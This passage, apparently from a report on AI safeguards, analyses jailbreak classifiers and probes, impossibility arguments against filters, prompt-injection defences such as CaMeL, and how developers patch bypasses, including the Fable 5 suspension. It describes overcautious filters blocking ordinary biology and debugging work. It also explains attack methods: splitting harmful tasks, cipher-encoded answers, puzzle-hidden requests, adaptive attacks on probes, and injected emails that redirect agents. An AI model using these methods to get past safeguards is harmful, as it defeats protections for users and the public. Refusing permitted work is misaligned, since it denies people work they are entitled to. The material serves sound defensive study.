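The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request. It needed 50% more computing than the 2025 design, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to decide which exchanges need it. They chose a linear probe that scores each token from activations the model has already computed in all its layers. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

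A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, so training the probe to flag every token of it would also make it flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight in training to the places where the probe's average score over 16 tokens is highest. The averaging also makes it unlikely that a single odd word will stop an answer.

The probe can afford many false positives because it only sends exchanges to the second stage, where the final score is

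0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (exchange classifier's score).

Combining filters helps because they tend to make different mistakes. For a month, Cunningham and colleagues ran a combined system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The system's probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

The table compares it with earlier designs, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

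| Design | Red-team attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Added computing (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

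If the 2025 design adds 23.7% to the computing required, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This is a clear saving, and it is consistent with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row.

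### What a small error rate means for a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,940 blocked requests, 950, or about 9%, are harmful. A company that banned everyone it blocked would mostly ban innocent people. If only 0.01% of requests were harmful, the same filter would block 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

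Harmful requests about weapons are probably rarer than the 0.1% in the example. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic, including mistaken flags. If it catches 95% of harmful requests, those requests can't make up much more than 0.05% of the traffic. When harmful requests are this rare, the false-positive rate largely determines whether people will tolerate the filter.

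The 50 harmful requests that get through may come from fewer than 50 people. If a user tries 20 times and the filter blocks 19 of the attempts, it has caught 95% of them, but the user still has the answer. The company therefore also needs to notice which users repeatedly trigger the filter.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

A classifier's score is a matter of degree, so the developer has to choose the level at which it blocks. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful request through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking costs less on average when (1 − p)B < pM, which means

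p > B/(B + M).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a mistaken block, the filter should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests close to that threshold are harmless. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the zone of requests that are probably harmless but deliberately blocked. Handing blocked requests to a weaker model makes a mistaken block less bad, which justifies a wider margin.

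Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes filters with a much wider safety margin than those on any of the company's earlier models. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block the first two, which are clearly criminal work such as writing ransomware and high-risk professional work such as developing exploits. It also blocks a large share of the third, which includes looking for flaws that other tools can already find. The fourth group is debugging and other routine work, which the filter should allow but sometimes blocks by mistake.

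The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may get it past the filter, but the requests closest to the filter's threshold are the least dangerous of those it blocks. Anthropic considers the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 a minor one of this kind.

Filters set with a safety margin also block some legitimate requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. At launch, the filter also blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results.

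A developer can reduce these mistakes without simply changing the classifier's threshold. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules that summer to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. Biology hand-overs fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no detection rate. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't rely on Fable 5 for their work.

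### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave three arguments that no filter of this kind can work in every case. The first uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. But antivirus companies have never found a reliable way to recognise all malware, and a filter on a model that writes code faces the same problem.

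Their second argument is that if a user can ask for the answer in any reversible code, any string of characters might be a forbidden text in disguise. A filter that checks only the answer would then have to block everything or nothing. The 2025 answer classifier has much the same weakness. An exchange classifier can see the instruction to use a code, unless the attacker hides that too. Today's models also lose some of their ability when they encode their answers. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a tool for running programs can apply a cipher without mistakes, so this loss may not offer protection for long.

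The third argument, and the hardest to answer, is that an attacker can divide a harmful task into harmless parts, request them in separate conversations and assemble the results. For example, ransomware and backup software both need a function that encrypts files. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the connection between the requests, however accurate it is.

The attacker does have to know how the parts fit together. A competent programmer often will, so splitting is a serious problem for filters against cyberattacks. A novice who wants a weapon usually lacks exactly that knowledge, although the model may supply some of it. Long tasks also favour the defender. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is

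0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that an imperfect filter can still prevent most of the harm, but real steps aren't independent, because one good jailbreak may work on all of them. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling who may use a model and monitoring what each user does over time.

### The cryptographic argument

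Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a more general result about filters that are weaker than the model they guard. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which take little time to make but a long, fixed amount of computing to solve. The attack in the proof works like this:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle.
2. A language model writes an innocent prompt. It normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words, but the attacker substitutes the digits of the puzzle.
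3. The digits look random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other innocent prompt.
4. The target model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof of this assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe.

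Deployed filters meet one of the theorem's conditions. The exchange classifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. But Ball and colleagues designed the target model in the proof to decode these prompts, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. Ordinary models don't search prompts for puzzles hidden in word choices, although attackers do get models to reassemble requests scattered through a text.

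The theorem also covers only filters that judge the prompt from outside the model. A probe checks the model's activations, where traces of the request may appear once the model has decoded it, and an answer classifier checks the model's reply. So the theorem doesn't rule out the 2026 design, but it is a strong argument against relying on an input check alone.

A second theorem covers filters on a model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies only if some answers are harmful in ways that no efficient program can recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. Instructions for making a nerve agent would not count, because a chemist can recognise them. As models take on longer and more complicated work, more of their answers may be as hard to judge as the business plan.

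### When attackers target the probe

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. Tests on small open-weight models are less encouraging. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) examined a detector whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings. When the attack was also designed to keep the detector's warning signal low, 46% of attempts succeeded on average.

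Their replacement checks the model's refusal signal at several layers and tokens. To get an answer, an attacker now has to suppress that signal while making it look normal everywhere the detector checks. Their best attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, likewise found that existing detectors caught almost no adaptive attacks. Their proposed detector checks at each layer of the model whether a prompt's activations resemble those of harmless prompts. It still caught 85% of adaptive attacks. In another test, it wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake.

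In both studies, the people who designed the repair also designed the adaptive attacks on it, so the results deserve some suspicion. However, these attackers could use the model's weights to calculate which changes would fool the detector, whereas someone attacking Claude over the internet has to learn from which requests get through.

### Image filters, and filters that anyone can remove

Stable Diffusion, released with open weights in 2022, came with a filter that checked each finished picture. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Javier Rando and colleagues worked out what it did. The filter used CLIP to turn the picture into a list of numbers v and compared it with stored lists c₁ to c₁₇ for 17 forbidden concepts. It blocked the picture if, for any concept i,

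cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the threshold for that concept.

The developers had published the lists of numbers but not the words they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a large vocabulary through CLIP and looking for matches. All the concepts were sexual, so the filter ignored violence and gore. A picture with enough unrelated detail could also stay below the threshold.

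Anyone with the model on their own computer could switch the filter off with a small change to the code, so they didn't need to fool it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came with this filter, was still the most popular model for making child abuse images in 2024.

The same applies to filters for open-weight language models. A developer can publish a good classifier alongside the weights, and a company that builds a product on the model may want to use it. But an attacker can run the model without the classifier, which takes even less effort than fine-tuning the model to stop refusing.

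## Limiting what a deceived model can do

The victim of a prompt injection is the person running the model, who wants the protections left on. The defender can therefore expect controls built around the model to stay in place, even if its weights are open. The defender should design those controls on the assumption that the attacker's text will sometimes fool the model, since Nasr and colleagues got past nearly every prompt-based defence and filter they attacked in 2025.

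Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, open his files and send messages. The user asks it to send Bob the budget report, using the address in the latest email about the project. An attacker wrote that email. It might tell the assistant to forward the user's private files to the attacker, or it might only give the attacker's address as Bob's.

### Why there is no clean fix

SQL injection, an older attack on databases, has a fix that works. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a command can get the database to run it. With parameterised queries, the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never treats the text as a command.

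A language model does not process instructions separately from data. If it reads an attacker's email while handling a user's request, it predicts each token from both together. A developer can mark the email as untrusted or train the model to ignore orders in it, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey those orders.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix. He prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can repair ordinary confused deputies, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He also fears that developers will repeat the mistake they made with databases, which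 they built into many websites before protecting them. It took about a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made SQL injection rare.

His argument is about how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model that can keep instructions and data apart, and some researchers are trying to train one. He says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. But a company deploying an assistant today has to use today's models, so it needs to limit the damage a deceived model can do.

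### Fewer privileges and human approval

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. David C recommends a simple version that came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to what that person should have. In the example, the assistant loses access to the user's files and outgoing mail when it opens the stranger's email. The email may still fool the model, but the attack fails because the model can't open the private files.

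The user's own request fails too, because the assistant has to read the email and then send a file. A looser rule could still let the assistant access the project folder and send mail. The attacker then can't get the other private files, but he can still get the budget report. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper's designs make a similar trade-off, gaining security by deliberately preventing an agent from doing arbitrary tasks.

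Human approval can stop the attack later, just before the message goes out. The system shows the user the recipient and the attachments and waits for his approval. He would probably notice many private files addressed to a stranger, but he is less likely to notice a false address for Bob, because he did ask for the report to go to Bob.

User approval works best when requests for it are rare, because people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes this fatigue and notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

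The approval screen also has to show the real recipient and files, taken from the command the system is about to run, because a fooled model's description of its own actions is unreliable. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attempts and succeeded against all 13 leading models.

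### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but it is never given the email, which goes to a reader that has no tools. The system stores whatever the reader extracts under a label, and the planner refers to the label without receiving the text itself.

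With this design, the order to forward private files gets no further than the reader. Even if the reader is completely fooled, it can't open or send anything, and the planner gets no indication that the email contained an order.

The false address still works, because the plan correctly sends the report to whatever address the reader extracts, and the reader extracts the attacker's. Separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

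### Tracking where each value came from

Debenedetti and colleagues' remedy is CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). The planner writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the example, it might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email("project")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", email)
report  = open_file("budget report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
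```

A special interpreter runs the program and keeps two tags on every value. One tag records the value's sources and the other records who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value computed from other values keeps a record of their sources. Here, the address came from the email, so it is as untrusted as the email. The report's tag lists the people who may read it.

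Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that checks the tags and allows or refuses the action. A sensible policy for `send_email` would require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. The attacker's address isn't on the report's list, so the interpreter stops the attack at the last line of the program. It can then ask the user whether to send to the unfamiliar address. The user gets the same question if Bob really has a new address, but doesn't have to approve messages to people already on the list.

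*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. Suppose the plan is to send the report if the email describes it as urgent and otherwise to save a draft. The attacker can word the email to trigger either action, but he can't add a third.

Unlike filters and refusal training, the guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so it holds however cleverly the attacker words the email. It does depend on the user's request being trustworthy and the interpreter working correctly. Protection against the false address also depends on someone having written the right policy.

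### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, files, banking, Slack and travel. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a rerun in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a much more favourable summary of CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, in which CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with "comparable task performance". A rival's rerun, which used software adapted to a different setup, may well understate what CaMeL can do. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL's usefulness collapsed in reruns with its policies switched on.

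The difficulty arises partly because the planner has to write its program before any tool returns results. An ordinary agent can read a calendar tool's output before working out how to find the date. CaMeL's planner needs the output format in advance, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give it. Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats to every description, as CaMeL's designers had done.

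With that help, they tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a different benchmark in which several agents work together on professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop therefore seems to be smaller with better models, but losing about one task in eight is still a large reduction.

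### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL controls what happens to information but doesn't check whether it is true. If the model reading the attacker's email is fooled into reporting that tomorrow's meeting has moved to Friday, the assistant may give the user a false summary without breaking any rule.

Separating the planner from the reader also can't help much when a user asks the model to follow a document's instructions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a planner that handled this task by writing a loop with an instruction for each of its tools. With the policies off, whoever wrote the file could then choose the tools, so the separation no longer protected the user. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the rerun.

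Writing these policies and keeping them up to date is a burden, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. The policies also apply to only one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. No single action breaks this rule, so there is no natural place to check it. Their extension checks the whole plan before running it and sends any plan that could break a rule back to the planner for repair. It handles loops conservatively by design, so it may reject some safe plans.

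CaMeL's guarantee can fail completely when several agents work together. Suppose one agent reads the user's email, a second sends messages, and a coordinator passes work between them, all using CaMeL. The coordinator puts a summary of the email into its request to the second agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. If the summary includes an attacker's instruction from the email, the second agent's planner treats that instruction as trusted.

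Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a database of job applicants. The user asked the agents to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, but an instruction hidden in the database caused the last agent to also email the data to an outsider. Their fix keeps instructions and data separate between agents, much as parameterised queries do for a database, and the interpreter enforces the separation.

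They then ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, using a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the repair. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the argument from the design is better evidence for the repair than the zero success rate.

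Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they must interpret pictures that an attacker may control. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for such agents that uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A cross-check by two models raised this to 6.57 times, and an attack that altered pixels still got past it.

### A check that knew what to look for

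Some protections in ordinary code are much simpler than CaMeL. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) compared nine configurations using more than 20,000 attacks. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, into the hidden instructions that an application gives its model. An attacking model tried to extract the secrets through ordinary conversation. The researchers call this prompt injection, but it doesn't fit the definition used so far because the attacker is the user.

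Both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. In each round the attacker sent ten messages, kept the five most successful and rewrote them. A program scored every reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for the assistant's name or phrases from the instructions. The table shows when each defence first let through a reply scoring at least 0.9, the score for all three secrets alone.

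| Defence | Round of the first reply scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Checking incoming messages with fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal the secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Giving the hidden instructions priority over the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules at the end | 277 |
| Checking replies for text from the hidden instructions | None in 500 |
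| All of these together | None in 500 |
| All except the check on replies | None in 500, but small leaks |

The ninth configuration, with no defence, gave up everything by round 9. Deep and colleagues conclude that only the check on replies held, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included it. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

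By their definition, any score above zero is a leak, so the combination without that check failed. But its worst score was 0.10, which is too low for a reply containing even one secret. Several weak defences together therefore protected the secrets for 500 rounds, with no guarantee that the protection would last longer.

The check on replies worked because the application already had the secrets. A few lines of code can search a reply for three known strings, and an attacker's message can't make the code ignore them. The fixed patterns for incoming messages were also code, but they weren't enough, because there are endless ways to ask for a secret and no list of patterns can cover them all.

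The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the scoring program searched for copied text much as the filter did. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it into code, the filter could have missed it and the scoring program would not have counted it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

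This check would not protect the user in the email example. He has no short list of strings that must never leave his computer, and the same budget report may go to Bob but not to the attacker. A check on the assistant's reply also comes too late if the assistant has already sent the file. CaMeL's policies are also ordinary code, but they run before the file is sent and compare the recipient with the people allowed to read it. For passwords and access codes, Deep and colleagues suggest using a separate service so that the model never receives them, which is better than this check.

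### How often injections still work

Developers' own figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat set out what four companies had published by mid-2026. Anthropic tested four kinds of use and, for some of them, reported how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.

In late 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which puts models from different developers through the same tests. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model. The highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose model still had the highest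 rate.

Neither report says what its percentages are percentages of. They may be the share of test scenarios in which at least one of 15 attacks worked. If so, and if real assistants behave the same way, an attacker who sent 15 emails to each of 1,000 users would hijack about 23 assistants running the best model and 943 running the worst. Choosing a better model clearly helps, but access to 23 users' private files may be enough for the attacker.

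CaMeL's designers, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that it leaves prompt injection attacks "not fully solved," in a passage Willison quotes. David C advises developers to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and to consider leaving language models out of any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

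## Finding and patching bypasses after release

A developer who releases a model has to expect that someone will get past its safeguards, and needs a routine for learning about bypasses and responding to them. Developers have borrowed this routine from software security, where people have reported, rated and patched flaws for decades. A company that runs its own model can deploy a fix faster than most software makers can, because users have nothing to install, but the fix does less than a software patch.

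### From report to retest

Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021, is a useful comparison. It was in Log4j, a free component that many products use to keep logs. An attacker who could get a certain kind of text into a log could make the product fetch and run their code. The first patch was incomplete. The maintainers then removed the feature that interpreted such text, after which no wording of a logged message could trigger the flaw.

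| Step | Flaw in ordinary software | Bypass of a model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Privately to the maintainer, often with a deadline for publication | To the few developers that offer a route, with no agreed deadline |
| Reproduce | The same input on the same version usually gives the same result | The same prompt may work on some tries and fail on others |
| Rate severity | CVSS, an established scale from 0 to 10 | Draft scales, the first from July 2026 |
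| Fix | Correct the code responsible | Train a filter, or the model, on examples of the bypass |
| Check for side effects | Run the existing tests | Count the harmless requests that the new version blocks |
| Retest | Confirm that the flaw is gone | Estimate how often the technique and its variations still work |

Many researchers who find a jailbreak have nowhere to report it. Gleave says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bug-bounty site.

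Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers. He and his co-authors write that, despite these contacts, developers still dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act. A researcher who finds a software flaw can press the developer to fix it by setting a deadline, often 90 days, and publishing when it passes. A careful researcher has less leverage with a jailbreak, because publishing it gives everybody a working technique and the developer may never manage to block all its variations.

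Jailbreaks can also be hard to reproduce. If a prompt works once in 20 tries, a developer who tries it only ten times will probably not see it work. Soon after Fable 5's launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards by using several agents together. Anthropic replied that his posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Settling such a dispute requires the full sequence of prompts and a count of both successes and failures.

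### Why the fix covers a pattern

A jailbreak works because the model has the ability to give the harmful answer, and because neither its refusal training nor its filters caught the request. The developer can't fix this by removing a feature, as the maintainers of Log4j could with the one that caused their flaw. Unlearning is supposed to remove the ability, but so far it has mostly hidden it.

What the developer can improve is the recognition. A typical fix is to retrain the classifier on many variations of the reported prompts, along with harmless requests that look similar. If the old filter blocked a set of inputs B, and P is the set that the retrained filter now treats as resembling the report, the new filter blocks roughly

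B ∪ P.

Harmful requests that neither the original defence nor the patch covers still get through, and harmless requests that the patch covers become new false positives. Retraining can also change which requests the original defence blocks, so the developer has to rerun earlier jailbreaks to check that none works again.

New false positives are easy to underestimate. If the retrained filter blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests, a test on 10,000 stored harmless requests would show about 10 extra blocks, though chance could make the count anything from 5 to 16. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, the filter would block an extra 10,000 each day.

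If 300 independent attempts at the technique all fail in the retest, its success rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb given earlier. The attempts have to differ from the examples used in training, or the retest only measures whether the filter has memorised those examples. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private for the same reason.

### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that participants in an outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

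Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials.

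On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals and users outside the United States from both models (Washington Examiner, *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). The order included foreign nationals living in the United States, among them many of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users worldwide.

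Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It reported that three less capable models also found the bugs in Amazon's report: Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. In its view, the technique unlocked only work within the filter's safety margin, which is blocked even though it is probably harmless.

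The government acted on national security grounds, and the argument for acting doesn't depend on the specific bugs Amazon found. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass within three days of launch might have been the first sign of a much larger weakness in those safeguards. Anthropic told officials that other models could do the same, but they had only its word for this at the time. Jassy had also reportedly raised broader concerns about the most advanced models.

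Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique is not dangerous, because a prompt that gets Fable 5 to find easy bugs might also get it to find hard ones. A direct test would use the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic does say the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5.

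Outsiders mostly agreed with Anthropic about how serious the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her. She told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and found both "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had just restricted the model, so it had little reason to be generous.

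A broader study that month, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), was less reassuring. A red team used HackAgent, a tool from the AI Security Lab at the Italian institute AI4I, to run four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. The team reports that both models resisted most attacks, but that more gaps remained than the averages suggest. This doesn't contradict the bug bounty or FAR.AI's search that found no universal jailbreak, because a model can have many small gaps without having one.

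### What the new classifier changed

Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it worked with the government to train a classifier against it. The classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

The 99% figure applies to only one technique. It doesn't cover a different technique that reaches the same result, which is what an attacker would try next. Anthropic adds that when the original technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

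The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder. These mistaken blocks are hard to avoid because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the bypass as "fix this code" in a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and a filter that checks only the request can't detect what the user will do with the answer.

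The patch probably kept nothing useful from attackers. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and demonstrate the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the patch mainly satisfied the government and inconvenienced programmers. If they are wrong, the patch may have closed a more serious gap, but then the hand-over to Opus 4.8 needs to be reviewed.

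Anthropic admits that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and says it aims for its staff and partners to find the serious ones first. It has also promised to give the US government each new safeguard it builds in response to a significant jailbreak, so that officials can test it independently. The UK's tests of OpenAI's models show how important such testing can be.

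### Six hours, and then more rounds

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the deployed system, as The Decoder also reports.

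OpenAI's fix may have worked, but outsiders had only the company's word for it. The configuration problem showed that even a well-trained filter gives no protection if the company sets it up wrongly, so the retest has to use the system that customers get.

In its system card, which describes a model's risks and tests, OpenAI rated the next model, GPT-5.6, "High" for cyber capability, below the top level of "Critical". The institute tested the model in several rounds. Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and that OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific ones the testers had reported.

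The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model appeared to do as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. Earlier tricks for getting past Claude's filters, by contrast, had made Claude much worse at difficult science questions.

When developers train a model to resist particular patterns of jailbreak, testers normally find similar ones in every later round. Each round of training covers the jailbreaks that the testers reported, and they then look for wordings that it doesn't cover. If the same thing happened with patches to ordinary software, the team would suspect that it had missed the cause of the flaw.

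The institute's testers may also be better placed than most attackers. For an earlier project on biological misuse, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor requests, and switched off some protections so that they could attack the others separately. If they had similar help with GPT-5.5, an outsider would probably need more than six hours.

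An outside attacker also has to avoid losing their account. OpenAI describes account-level signals, monitoring and enforcement as further layers of protection for GPT-5.6. Tests with enforcement switched off therefore understate the protection of the whole system. They are still the right way to check whether the filters work, because an attacker who loses one account can open another.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

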